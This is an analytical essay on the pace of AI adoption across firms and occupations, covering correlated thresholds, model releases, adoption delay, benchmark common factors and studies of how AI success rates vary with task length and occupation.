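On the date when expected adoption is 50%, actual adoption is exactly 50% if ρ = 0. If ρ = 0.96, there is a 79% chance that it is below 10% or above 90%. Vasicek found that the distribution of outcomes has a single hump when ρ is below one half and a U shape when ρ is above it. As ρ approaches 1, actual adoption approaches either 0% or 100%.

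A lender who wrongly assumes that losses follow a normal distribution can hold far too little capital. If each loan has a 1% chance of default, the expected loss is 1% of the portfolio at any correlation. But if ρ is 0.4, a lender who wants a 99.9% chance of covering the losses needs capital equal to 11 standard deviations, or about 30% of the portfolio. If losses followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the lender would need only 3.1 standard deviations, or about 9%.

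Epidemiologists have the same problem when they summarise forecasts date by date. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, simulated outbreaks on an imaginary island that were identical except for their starting dates. When they summarised the simulations date by date, the peak appeared to be between 2,000 and 3,000 infections, but every simulation peaked above 4,000. The effect is smaller in real forecasts. In three sets of Danish COVID-19 simulations, between 38% and 67% of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for their date.

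Date-by-date error bands therefore do not solve the problem, because even a wide band does not show how steep the paths inside it are. Juul and colleagues suggest ranking whole curves, or counting how often a particular scenario occurs in the simulations. For AI adoption, a forecaster could simulate many complete paths and report the share in which adoption rises by more than, say, 30 percentage points within some 12-month period.

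A forecaster can also learn about Z by watching the first adopters, but gets less warning when thresholds are correlated. In the example, adoption looks much the same at 2% whether ρ is 0 or 0.96, but going from there to 50% takes nearly seven years at ρ = 0 and 16 months at ρ = 0.96.

An average over firms describes the actual economy, because the economy contains all the firms, whereas a forecaster's average over Z does not describe any future that could occur. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026), an organisation gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever is cheaper after allowing for risk. Banerjee and Singh conclude that an organisation's workforce changes in discrete jumps. This follows from their assumptions, but a thousand organisations that jump on different dates produce a smooth total. Similarly, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review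 of studies of learning, averages over groups of animals hide how quickly many individuals go from novice to expert, though the gradual average is accurate for the group.

### Releases that move the driver in steps

So far the driver has moved smoothly, but AI developers improve their products by releasing new models. If a release moves the driver by a distance d, the largest share of adopters it can carry past their thresholds at once is

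2Φ( d / (2σ√(1−ρ)) ) − 1

A release worth half a standard deviation of the thresholds (d = 0.5σ) can move at most 20% of potential adopters past their thresholds when the correlation between thresholds, ρ, is 0, 38% when ρ = 0.75 and 79% when ρ = 0.96. If σ = 1 and thresholds are measured in the logarithm of cost, this release is equivalent to a 39% price cut.

These shares are for a release that arrives in the middle of the wave, when expected adoption is about 50%. If ρ = 0.96, the forecaster should again expect the release to move 20% of adopters past their thresholds. But there is about a one in five chance that it moves more than half of them, and a better than even chance that it moves fewer than 5%. So a run of releases with little effect on adoption is weak evidence that the next will also have little effect.

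Frequent releases make each jump in adoption smaller without slowing adoption over the year. At ρ = 0.96, if a year's progress arrives in one release, it can push 55% of adopters past their thresholds in a day. If it arrives in 12 equal monthly releases, no release pushes more than 5% past their thresholds, but the year's total is still 55%.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the size of real steps from sales of language models to businesses through Microsoft's cloud service Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. On an index that combines several benchmark scores, the top score rose from 0.08 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.24 with GPT-4. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, brought a jump of similar size, and the advances between o1 and late 2025 were smaller and more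 frequent. Prices of closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can offer, changed in 1.8% of weeks. New versions often cost about the same as the ones they replaced, so customers of these models got most of their improvement in steps.

Demirer and colleagues caution that a one-point gain may be worth more at some places on the index than at others. Converting the jump at o1 into standard deviations of firms' thresholds would require measuring those thresholds. Customers' reactions to releases also varied. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly took business from earlier Sonnet models, so they probably pushed few new uses past their thresholds. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained users without an immediate loss for other models. That looks more like new use, though some of these customers may have moved from services outside the data.

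### Clusters of similar adopters

A model with a single common factor treats airlines, hospitals and software companies as one group. If thresholds are similar within each industry but differ between industries, adoption comes in several steps.

Suppose three groups of equal size have average thresholds of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The overall standard deviation is 1, as in the smooth case, but 96% of the variance lies between the groups. With g = 0.3, the groups adopt four years apart, and each takes 1.7 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Adoption across all three groups takes 8.7 years to cover the same range, close to the 8.5 years for a single normal distribution. But it rises 18 percentage points in its fastest year and less than one point in the slowest years between steps. A release equal to half a standard deviation can move at most 26%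 of all adopters past their thresholds, but up to 79% of one group.

The steps are visible only if the groups are far enough apart. Two equal groups merge into a single hump if their averages are less than two within-group standard deviations apart, which here means 16 months. Many small industries with different thresholds would therefore produce a nearly smooth national curve. The steps also move closer together if the cost falls faster. If it fell tenfold each year, the three groups would adopt about six months apart.

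Demirer and colleagues found signs of such clusters. Programmers mostly use models close to the best available, while those using AI for translation or role-play mostly choose much weaker ones. Even at the 90th percentile of all tokens (the chunks of text by which developers measure use), the model was well below the frontier. These figures cover only uses that have already crossed their thresholds, so they don't show how tightly the remaining thresholds cluster above the frontier, which matters more for future jumps. Users may also choose a stronger model than the task requires. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology firms, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use.

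A one-factor model can sometimes approximate a model with many factors. Vasicek's one-factor formula fitted the worst losses reasonably well in a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, even though the simulation had 14 common factors. But a lender mainly needs to know the total lost by a certain date. For adoption, the order and spacing of the steps also matter, and the formula leaves them out.

### Delay as a second smoother

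Even if a release carries most firms past their thresholds on one day, delay in acting will spread out their adoption. If they adopt at a yearly rate λ, as in Young's model of social thresholds, the share that has acted by time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.5, about 4% of these firms act in the first month, half act within about 1.4 years, and 90% act within 4.6 years.

Delay matters most when differences in thresholds do little smoothing. With a steady driver, σ = 1 and g = 0.3, a λ of 0.5 lengthens the 10–90 time from 8.5 years to 9.8 at ρ = 0, and from 1.7 years to 4.8 at ρ = 0.96. A forecaster who expects highly correlated thresholds therefore needs a good estimate of λ more than one who expects independent thresholds.

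A constant λ may overstate this protection for large jumps. In *Microeconomic Adjustment Hazards and Aggregate Dynamics* (Caballero and Engel, 1993), each firm's chance of acting depends on the gap between its current position and the one it would choose if change were free. If the chance is the same for all gaps, the economy behaves as if every firm closed a fixed fraction of its gap each period. Caballero and Engel argue that the chance should rise with the gap, because firms tolerate small gaps better than large ones. A model in which the chance rises with the gap also explained changes in American manufacturing employment better than one with a constant chance.

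*Explaining Investment Dynamics in U.S. Manufacturing* (1994) shows that when the fixed costs of change vary at random, a firm is more likely to change the more it would gain. Replacing a call centre's software, for instance, is cheaper when the old contract is about to end. A small saving justifies the switch only then, while a large one does so at almost any time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firms that have not yet acted do so at a yearly rate of 0.2 + 4s², where s is the fraction of a task's cost that AI would save. If AI saves 10%, the rate is 0.24 and half of the firms have acted after 2.9 years. If it saves 50%, the rate is 1.2 and half have acted after seven months. In this example, delay spreads out the effect of a small improvement much more than the effect of a large one.

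Several small improvements can also leave a backlog of firms that have put off adopting AI. In Caballero and Engel's model, the response to a new shock depends on the size of the gaps firms already have, so if the backlog is large, another modest release could set off more adoption than the earlier ones did. This evidence comes from hiring and firing, which firms can reverse, so the rates may differ for AI, but larger gains should still shorten delay.

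### What researchers would have to measure

The steepness of the actual curve depends on σ√(1−ρ), the spread of thresholds among firms and tasks at one date. Researchers can measure this spread without knowing ρ, because all firms surveyed on the same day share the same Z. They could offer randomly chosen firms the same AI service at different prices and see how many accept each price. If 10% would accept $100 a month and 90% would accept $60, adoption in the group would rise from 10% to 90% in 1.7 years with the cost falling by 26% a year. Estimating ρ itself is much harder, because AI provides only one draw of Z.

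The price offers should cover different tasks as well as different firms. Making the same offers just before and just after a major release would measure the jump in the same units. If the release raised the price a typical firm would accept from $60 to $99, the jump was 0.5 on the logarithmic scale.

Measuring λ requires following firms for which AI is already profitable and recording how long they take to adopt it. A single average would not be enough, since a talk abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reports that the speed of adopting language models differs substantially between industries, firm sizes and models, though these differences reflect both delay and differences in thresholds. If the rate also rises with the gain, estimating λ from today's small gains would understate how quickly firms would respond to a large advance.

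## One general model serving many tasks

An airline's refund agent and a bank's loan agent may run on the same language model. A new version of the model can improve both on the same day, along with tools that a law firm and a publisher use for other tasks.

Economists call a technology with uses throughout the economy a *general-purpose technology*. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) summarises the standard definition, which comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg in the 1990s, as three characteristics: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so lowers its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Electricity and computers are the usual examples. The definition does not require sectors to adopt the technology at the same time.

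A factory that switched to electricity had to buy its own motors and wiring. Around 1900, textile mills began to replace the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts, and motors for individual machines spread only after 1915. A mill that had just bought a motor got no benefit when a better one came out. By contrast, an AI developer's model runs in a data centre on machines its customers don't own, and a customer can often move to a new version by changing a line in its settings.

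The history only partly supports the idea that sectors adopted past technologies at different times because each needed its own machines. The 15 manufacturing industries in Jovanovic and Rousseau's data electrified at much the same time, mostly between 1899 and 1919, although each needed its own motors. Computers spread less evenly. By 1975 they and their software made up more than 5% of the capital of six sectors out of 62, while some others made no substantial use of them until after 1985. The comparison is rough, because the electricity data cover only factories, all of which needed power to turn machines. Industries that adopt a technology together may also adopt it slowly. Electricity took about 35 years to go from 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry to its plateau.

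### How one model reaches many thresholds

Developers train a single model on a very wide range of material, so a new version tends to be better at many tasks. Google released Gemini 3 with a table of 19 benchmarks (standard tests) on which it led, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that one model leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Both companies are describing their own products, but Epoch AI also finds that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once.

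Most customers can also get a new model at about the same time. Hybrid corn took off in Georgia 12 years later than in Iowa, but a language model, unlike corn seed, doesn't need a regional version. Its developer can still restrict early access, and firms need time to test it.

Price cuts reach every use as well, but they may push few of them past their thresholds. For Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. On 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared AI models' results with those of human experts, without knowing which was which. An expert's work cost an average of $361 a task. Checking the result from OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $86, and the model itself cost less than a dollar. GPT-5's win rate against the experts was 39%. If an expert checks every result and redoes the other 61%, the average cost of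 a task is

0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307

which saves $54. Halving the price of the model would save another 38 cents, while a win rate 10 points higher would save another $36. Price matters more when an agent works for many hours or when software can check the results cheaply.

Agents for different tasks often share the software around the model, including connectors such as the Model Context Protocol, so an improvement to that software can also reach many occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with one general instruction to check its work and look at the finished pages.

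But agent software that works better overall does not work better in every occupation. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks in 35 occupations, based on duties that workers wanted to hand over to AI. On the 65 harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 out of 100 with the company's own agent program, Codex, and 34.6 with an alternative, OpenCode. In architecture and engineering, however, it scored 35.9 with Codex and 41.6 with OpenCode.

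Firms that rely on one model can also lose it at the same time. If its developer runs short of computing capacity or withdraws the model because of a safety problem, customers in every industry have to find a substitute. How much they lose depends on how good the next-best model is. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks, which would take a professional about two working days on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both fields, passing 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% and 21.5%. Without Opus 5.5, the best available pass rate would fall by more than half in healthcare but by only a tenth in finance. Firms that fear this may keep staff in reserve or pay for a second model, which makes adoption more expensive and raises their thresholds.

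### Evidence for a common factor in AI ability

If new models improve on many tests at once, a model that ranks high on one test should also rank high on others. Epoch AI compared the same models' rankings on pairs of tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high for tests from different fields (0.68) as for tests from the same field (0.79).

*Factor analysis* estimates a few unseen quantities that could explain such correlations. *Principal component analysis*, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. The share of the variance that the first factor or component explains indicates how well one number can summarize all the scores. Epoch AI found that the first component explains about half of the variance in benchmarks created since 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of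 LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five. In human intelligence tests, the share is usually 40% to 60%.

These shares are hard to compare. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), principal components absorb errors peculiar to individual tests, while factor analysis keeps them separate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the result also depends strongly on which models and tests are included. The 90% figure leaves out MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, whose correlation with the coding test HumanEval was only 0.04. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor, but also links between tests with similar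 content, such as mathematics, that the factor did not explain.

The correlation between two abilities also depends on the range of release dates in the sample. Suppose two abilities are related only because developers improve both every year. Each model's score on each ability is the average for its release date plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. Among models released over many years, whose averages have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models released within a few months, whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, since almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

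Epoch AI also considers two reasons why scores might move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent one in a second, smaller component that it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

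The distinction matters most for tasks with few buyers. In a deep world, an AI system would get better at filling in an obscure insurance form as it got better at everything else. In a contingent world, the insurers that use the form might have to wait until a developer decided that teaching a system to fill it in was worth the expense.

### Why a common factor does not mean a common date

Even a perfect common factor would leave open when each task becomes usable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, and for each benchmark Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that gives the expected score S of a model with index value x:

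S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here b is the benchmark's difficulty, the index value at which a model scores 50%, and a is the steepness of the curve. If a firm's task followed such a curve and the firm needed a score of R, it could switch when the index reached

x* = b + ln(R / (1 − R)) / a

Suppose two tasks both have a = 0.2, but b is 140 for one and 160 for the other. A model that outscores another on one task also outscores it on the other, so the rank correlation is perfect. But models need 20 more index points to reach the same score on the second task, which takes two years if the index rises by 10 points a year.

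Firms also require different scores, which spreads the dates further. On the first task, the software company requires 60% and could switch at an index of 142, while the airline requires 96% and could switch at 156. If the curve were half as steep, the two firms would be 28 points apart instead of 14.

Benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini has a capability index of 142 and scored 78% on a mock high-school mathematics competition but 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. The common factor across benchmarks supports treating AI capability as a single driver, but it does not support assuming that adoption thresholds are close together.

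### What keeps similar tasks apart

Tasks that look alike to a manager can differ greatly in difficulty. In one DAYJOB task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The same request would be much easier if the reports had no such mistake. A manager who can't tell the two cases apart has to judge the AI by how it handles the harder one.

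Private information also differs between firms. GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Two airlines could use the same model, but if one has written down its refund rules and the other relies on what experienced employees remember, connectors can give an agent only the first airline's rules.

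The cost of checking AI's work also affects adoption thresholds. With GDPval's average costs, AI breaks even at a win rate of (0.76 + 86)/361, or 24%. GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% was below this threshold, and o4-mini's 29.1% was above it. If checking a result takes half as long as doing the work, the break-even rate is about 50%.

Firms also differ in how complete they need the AI's work to be. DAYJOB counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets all of the experts' criteria, typically about 50 per task. When Finley and colleagues accepted attempts that met 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 24.7% to 62.4% in healthcare and from 23.9% to 58.3% in finance. A firm whose employees finish the AI's drafts could therefore switch to AI much earlier than one that sends the results straight to clients. The lower standard is riskier than the 90% figure suggests, because all criteria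 count equally and an attempt can pass without meeting the most important one.

Liability matters where rare errors are expensive. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. These make up a little under 2% of all tasks, so they would cancel the saving of $54 a task if each cost the firm about $3,000. If reviewers catch nine out of ten, each remaining failure would have to cost about $30,000 to cancel it. A hospital could lose far more than that in one lawsuit, while a marketing agency might only have to apologise to a client.

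Regulation can spread out adoption across industries but cause firms within an industry to adopt AI at around the same time. If the law required an employee to approve every loan, no bank could let an AI agent decide alone, however good the model became. On the day the rule ended, every bank for which the model was already good enough could switch. An insurer's decision to start covering AI errors could have a similar effect.

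### How far apart occupations stand

In 2025, experts judged that the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work on 47.6% of tasks. The strongest models were close to parity with humans in government, retail and wholesale, but all models had low win rates in some other sectors. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the top score at 74% in February 2026, and LLM Reference's *GDPval*, a secondary listing, gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. When averages are this high, gaps between occupations tend to narrow simply because the leading occupations' scores have little room to rise, so harder tests are more informative.

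The table shows the scores of four Claude Opus models on JobBench's harder tasks, all with Anthropic's own agent program.

| Occupational group | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and media | 35.6 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 64.2 |
| Business and finance | 27.8 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 46.1 |
| Office and administration | 16.0 | 33.3 | 47.3 | 47.8 |
| Computing and mathematics | 21.4 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
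| Architecture and engineering | 14.7 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 46.6 |
| Management | 15.2 | 16.7 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Other | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 20.9 | 25.6 | 18.1 | 25.4 |

Every group improved substantially, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups did not close. For OpenAI's models, it narrowed from 32 points with GPT-5.1-Codex to 20 with GPT-5.5.

Suppose AI became worth using in each group at a score of 35. Arts and media would have passed that score with Opus 4, architecture and engineering with Opus 4.5, office work and computing with Opus 4.6, and business and management with Opus 4.7. The mixed "other" group would have passed it with Opus 4.5, fallen below it, and then passed it again. The four releases span about a year, which is a short time for workers who have to retrain. If the threshold were 30, five of the seven groups would have passed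 it at the same time, with Opus 4.5.

The results for single occupations are very noisy, because 65 tasks cover 35 occupations. On the JobBench website, GPT-5.4 scores 12 on petroleum engineers' work and 72 on secretaries' work. But it scores 56 on human resources specialists' work, where the older GPT-5.2 scores 88.

DAYJOB has more tasks per field, and its results show progress across fields but also lasting gaps between them. The 23 configurations that passed at least one attempt ranked similarly in healthcare and finance, with a correlation of 0.82, but 21 of them did better in finance. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the pass rate rose from 8.4% to 24.7% in healthcare and from 11.3% to 23.9% in finance, which removed finance's lead. Between versions 1.2 and 1.3 of Meta's Muse Spark, it rose from 2.0% to 7.8% in healthcare and from 2.3% to 14.8% in finance, so finance's lead grew from 0.3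 to 7.0 percentage points.

Scores differ more between tests of very different work. According to Brand and Burnham, when the top score on GDPval was 74%, it was 30% on *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers banking, consulting and law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects such as animations and product designs. Part of the difference comes from how the tests grade work, and Brand and Burnham suspect that unsuitable software also held the models back on the last two.

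The choice of tasks probably makes occupations look more alike than they are. GDPval includes only occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. JobBench keeps only tasks on which its trial runs together met more than 90% of the grading criteria, which removes the tasks hardest for AI. APEX-Agents uses tasks that were revised to make them harder, which removes easy ones. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 new tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval does not cover. These tasks take experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's, but the paper's published results still use the original GDPval tasks.

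## Do AI success rates rise on all tasks together?

Progress on benchmarks may not match progress on ordinary work, because benchmark designers choose tasks that suit their purposes. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT FutureTech, instead uses tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers in each occupation do. It examines which of two patterns AI progress follows. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually on almost all tasks at once.

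### How workers judged the AI's answers

O\*NET lists 18,786 tasks. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote six examples of each task, of about 150 words each, and checked that a written answer would be enough and that the example contained all the necessary information. In one example, a restaurant's till system has failed and a waiter has to split the bill for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount and separate taxes on food and alcohol.

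The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit judges who lived in the United States and had worked in the occupation for at least six months. Judges rated five models' answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits and would find it minimally sufficient, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior quality. Nearly all judges estimated how long the task would take a person only after seeing the answers. One model failed the restaurant task because it charged $6 on each of two bills for half of a $6 plate of calamari.

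The main analysis counts a rating of 7 or more as a success and fits a logistic curve to the chance of success:

P(success) = Λ(α + β · log₁₀T)

T is the task's length in minutes of human work, and Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. The slope β is the change in log-odds when a task is ten times as long. To measure progress, the researchers added a term δR, where R is a model's release date in years, and fitted the extended equation only to frontier models, the best available at each date. The study's two versions give noticeably different estimates.

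| | April 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Slope β, all models | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Slope β, frontier models | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| Yearly gain δ in log-odds, frontier models | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Projected success on most tasks, without edits | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

In both estimates, success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. In the July estimate for all models, a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks succeeds on about 53% of ten-hour tasks. July's projection is higher than April's mostly because it is for a year later, and one more year of progress would raise April's 80–95% to about 86–97%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates by 2030 of 85–96% for answers of average quality and 78–91% for answers of superior quality.

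Newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount in log-odds, which is the main evidence that success rates rise on all tasks together. The same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points when the success rate is already high. At the July rate, a year of progress raises a 50% success rate to 60% but a 90% rate only to 93%. Success fell more steeply with task length for larger models than for smaller ones (a slope of −0.32 against −0.23), so greater size helped most with short tasks.

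AI success rates rose by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, but from different levels. Across all models, success ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on installation and repair tasks. At the frontier models' rate of progress, success rates take about two years to rise by that much. The estimates for single groups are unstable. For example, the slope for personal care was −0.93 in April and −0.39 in July, when the sample was more than three times as large.

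### METR's steeper curves

METR, a research non-profit, had found a pattern closer to a crashing wave. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it timed professionals on tasks, mostly in software, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks and scored each attempt as a success or failure. It fitted a logistic curve relating each AI's chance of success to the time the task took the professionals. The task length at which an AI succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) distinguishes this horizon from how long an AI can work by itself.

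When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated their equation on METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own. Curves for single AIs can be steeper still. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. The odds fall from 4 to 1 as length rises by a factor of 3.9, so the slope is

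−ln 4 / log₁₀(59/15) = −2.3

A single curve fitted to AIs of very different ability is flatter than each AI's own curve, which probably explains why the slope of −1.08 is shallower than −2.3. If an AI succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, its success rate on ten-hour tasks is 43% with a slope of −0.27, 25% with −1.08 and 9% with −2.3.

METR's slopes are also uncertain because few tasks determine them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long and on none between two and four hours, but only 14 samples cover the range from one to four hours. Results on very short tasks also affect the slope. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that if Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled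 to over two hours. The 50% horizon would have fallen despite the better performance because the fitted curve would have been steeper, with a slope of about −2.1 instead of about −1.3.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. A single slope for all AIs predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each. When they let difficulty vary freely with the time humans take, it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily beyond that. Even in METR's data, then, a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task can come within AI's reach at nearly the same time, though length separates longer tasks much better.

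### Why the two slopes differ

Some of METR's tasks take only seconds, and AI almost always gets these right. The occupational survey has no tasks that short. But when Mertens and colleagues dropped the shortest METR tasks, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

The survey's judges could also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical judge would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27. METR's estimates of task length, made without timing anyone, are typically wrong by a factor of about 2, so such errors are unlikely to explain most of the difference. Combining the results of 41 models doesn't explain the difference either, because the survey's curves for single models are not systematically steeper.

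Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task matters more. Their mathematical model treats a long task as a chain of steps in which one fatal mistake ruins the result, and the slope is steeper when longer tasks have longer chains. A program with one serious bug fails METR's test, but a training plan with a weak paragraph can still be acceptable. Differences in subject matter can't be the main reason for the survey's flatter slope, because its computing and mathematical tasks also have a slope of only −0.29. The survey's open-ended questions and human judges are a more likely cause.

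Another possible cause is that the survey's long tasks involved less work for the AI than for a person. One task, which judges said would take a week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. The prompt already gave the budget, constraints and required contents, and limited the answer to 700 words. A person would spend much of that week collecting this information and negotiating over it. The judges' estimates may include that work, but the AI didn't have to do it.

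Judges who make random mistakes would also flatten the curve. Suppose the true success rate is 90% on short tasks and 50% on long ones, and judges reverse one verdict in five at random. The measured rates are then 74% and 50%, and the difference in log-odds shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05. Even a perfect AI would score only 80%. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings probably doesn't bias their estimates much, but they had only one person judge each answer, so they can't measure how often two judges would disagree.

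### What the slope means for dates

The slope determines how long one kind of task takes to go from unreliable to reliable. Going from 50% to 90% success raises the log-odds by ln 9, or 2.2, so it takes 2.2/δ years. A task ten times as long reaches the same success rate |β|/δ years later. For METR's data, δ follows from the growth of the time horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about four months, which makes the horizon eight times longer each year. With a slope of −1.08, this gives

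δ = 1.08 × log₁₀8 = 0.98

The table applies the same arithmetic to each set of estimates. The last column covers the software company that needs a 60% success rate and the airline that needs 96%, assuming both want AI for tasks of the same length.

| Source of estimates | β | δ per year | From 50% to 90% on one task | Delay between 1-hour and 10-hour tasks | Delay between software company and airline |
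|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, July version | −0.31 | 0.41 | 5.3 years | 9 months | 6.7 years |
| Survey, April version | −0.39 | 0.37 | 6.0 years | 13 months | 7.5 years |
| METR, all AIs | −1.08 | 0.98 | 2.3 years | 13 months | 2.8 years |
| METR, slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 year | 13 months | 1.3 years |

A flat slope makes progress on each task gradual, but it also keeps success rates on short and long tasks close together. In the survey, log-odds of success rise slowly, but ten-hour tasks are only slightly behind one-hour tasks. Under the July estimates, when one-hour tasks reach 90% success, ten-hour tasks are at 87%. They would be at 75% with METR's slope of −1.08 and at 47% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope.

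Tasks of different lengths therefore reach a given success rate slightly closer together in the survey's rising tide than in METR's crashing wave. The middle 80% of the survey's tasks take a person between half an hour and 25 hours. If these tasks differed only in length, they would all reach any given success rate within 15 months of each other by the July estimates, and within 23 months at METR's rate. Mertens and colleagues similarly conclude that workers may find it hard to escape automation by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does less well.

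A flat slope spreads out the dates when firms that need different levels of accuracy adopt AI. By the July estimates, frontier models of August 2025 succeeded 60% of the time on tasks of nearly 70 hours, 70% of the time on tasks of two and a half hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of under three minutes. A firm's required success rate therefore affects when it adopts AI far more than the length of its tasks does. With this slope, the software company and the airline would switch nearly seven years apart, compared with less than three years with METR's slope of −1.08.

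The flat slope also makes task length a poor measure of progress. Raising a success rate from 50% to 52.5% multiplies the feasible task length by about 2.1 with the July slope, but by only 1.2 with a slope of −1.08. This is why the survey's doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than METR's four months, even though success rates on a given task rise more slowly in the survey. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

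### A smooth average can hide sudden changes

A 60% success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that a model succeeds 60% of the time on every such task, or that it always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the others. The survey results don't show which is true, because judges saw only one answer from each model to each example. METR's data can show this, because METR usually gives an AI eight attempts at each task, and Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model estimates a separate difficulty for every task.

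The distinction matters for a worker who spends most of the day on one task. If success rates rise on all tasks together, the AI gets gradually more reliable at that task. If individual tasks instead improve abruptly at different times, a new model may succeed at a task its predecessor always failed, even though the average over all tasks rises smoothly. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a year. Their data support this for large groups of tasks but not for individual ones.

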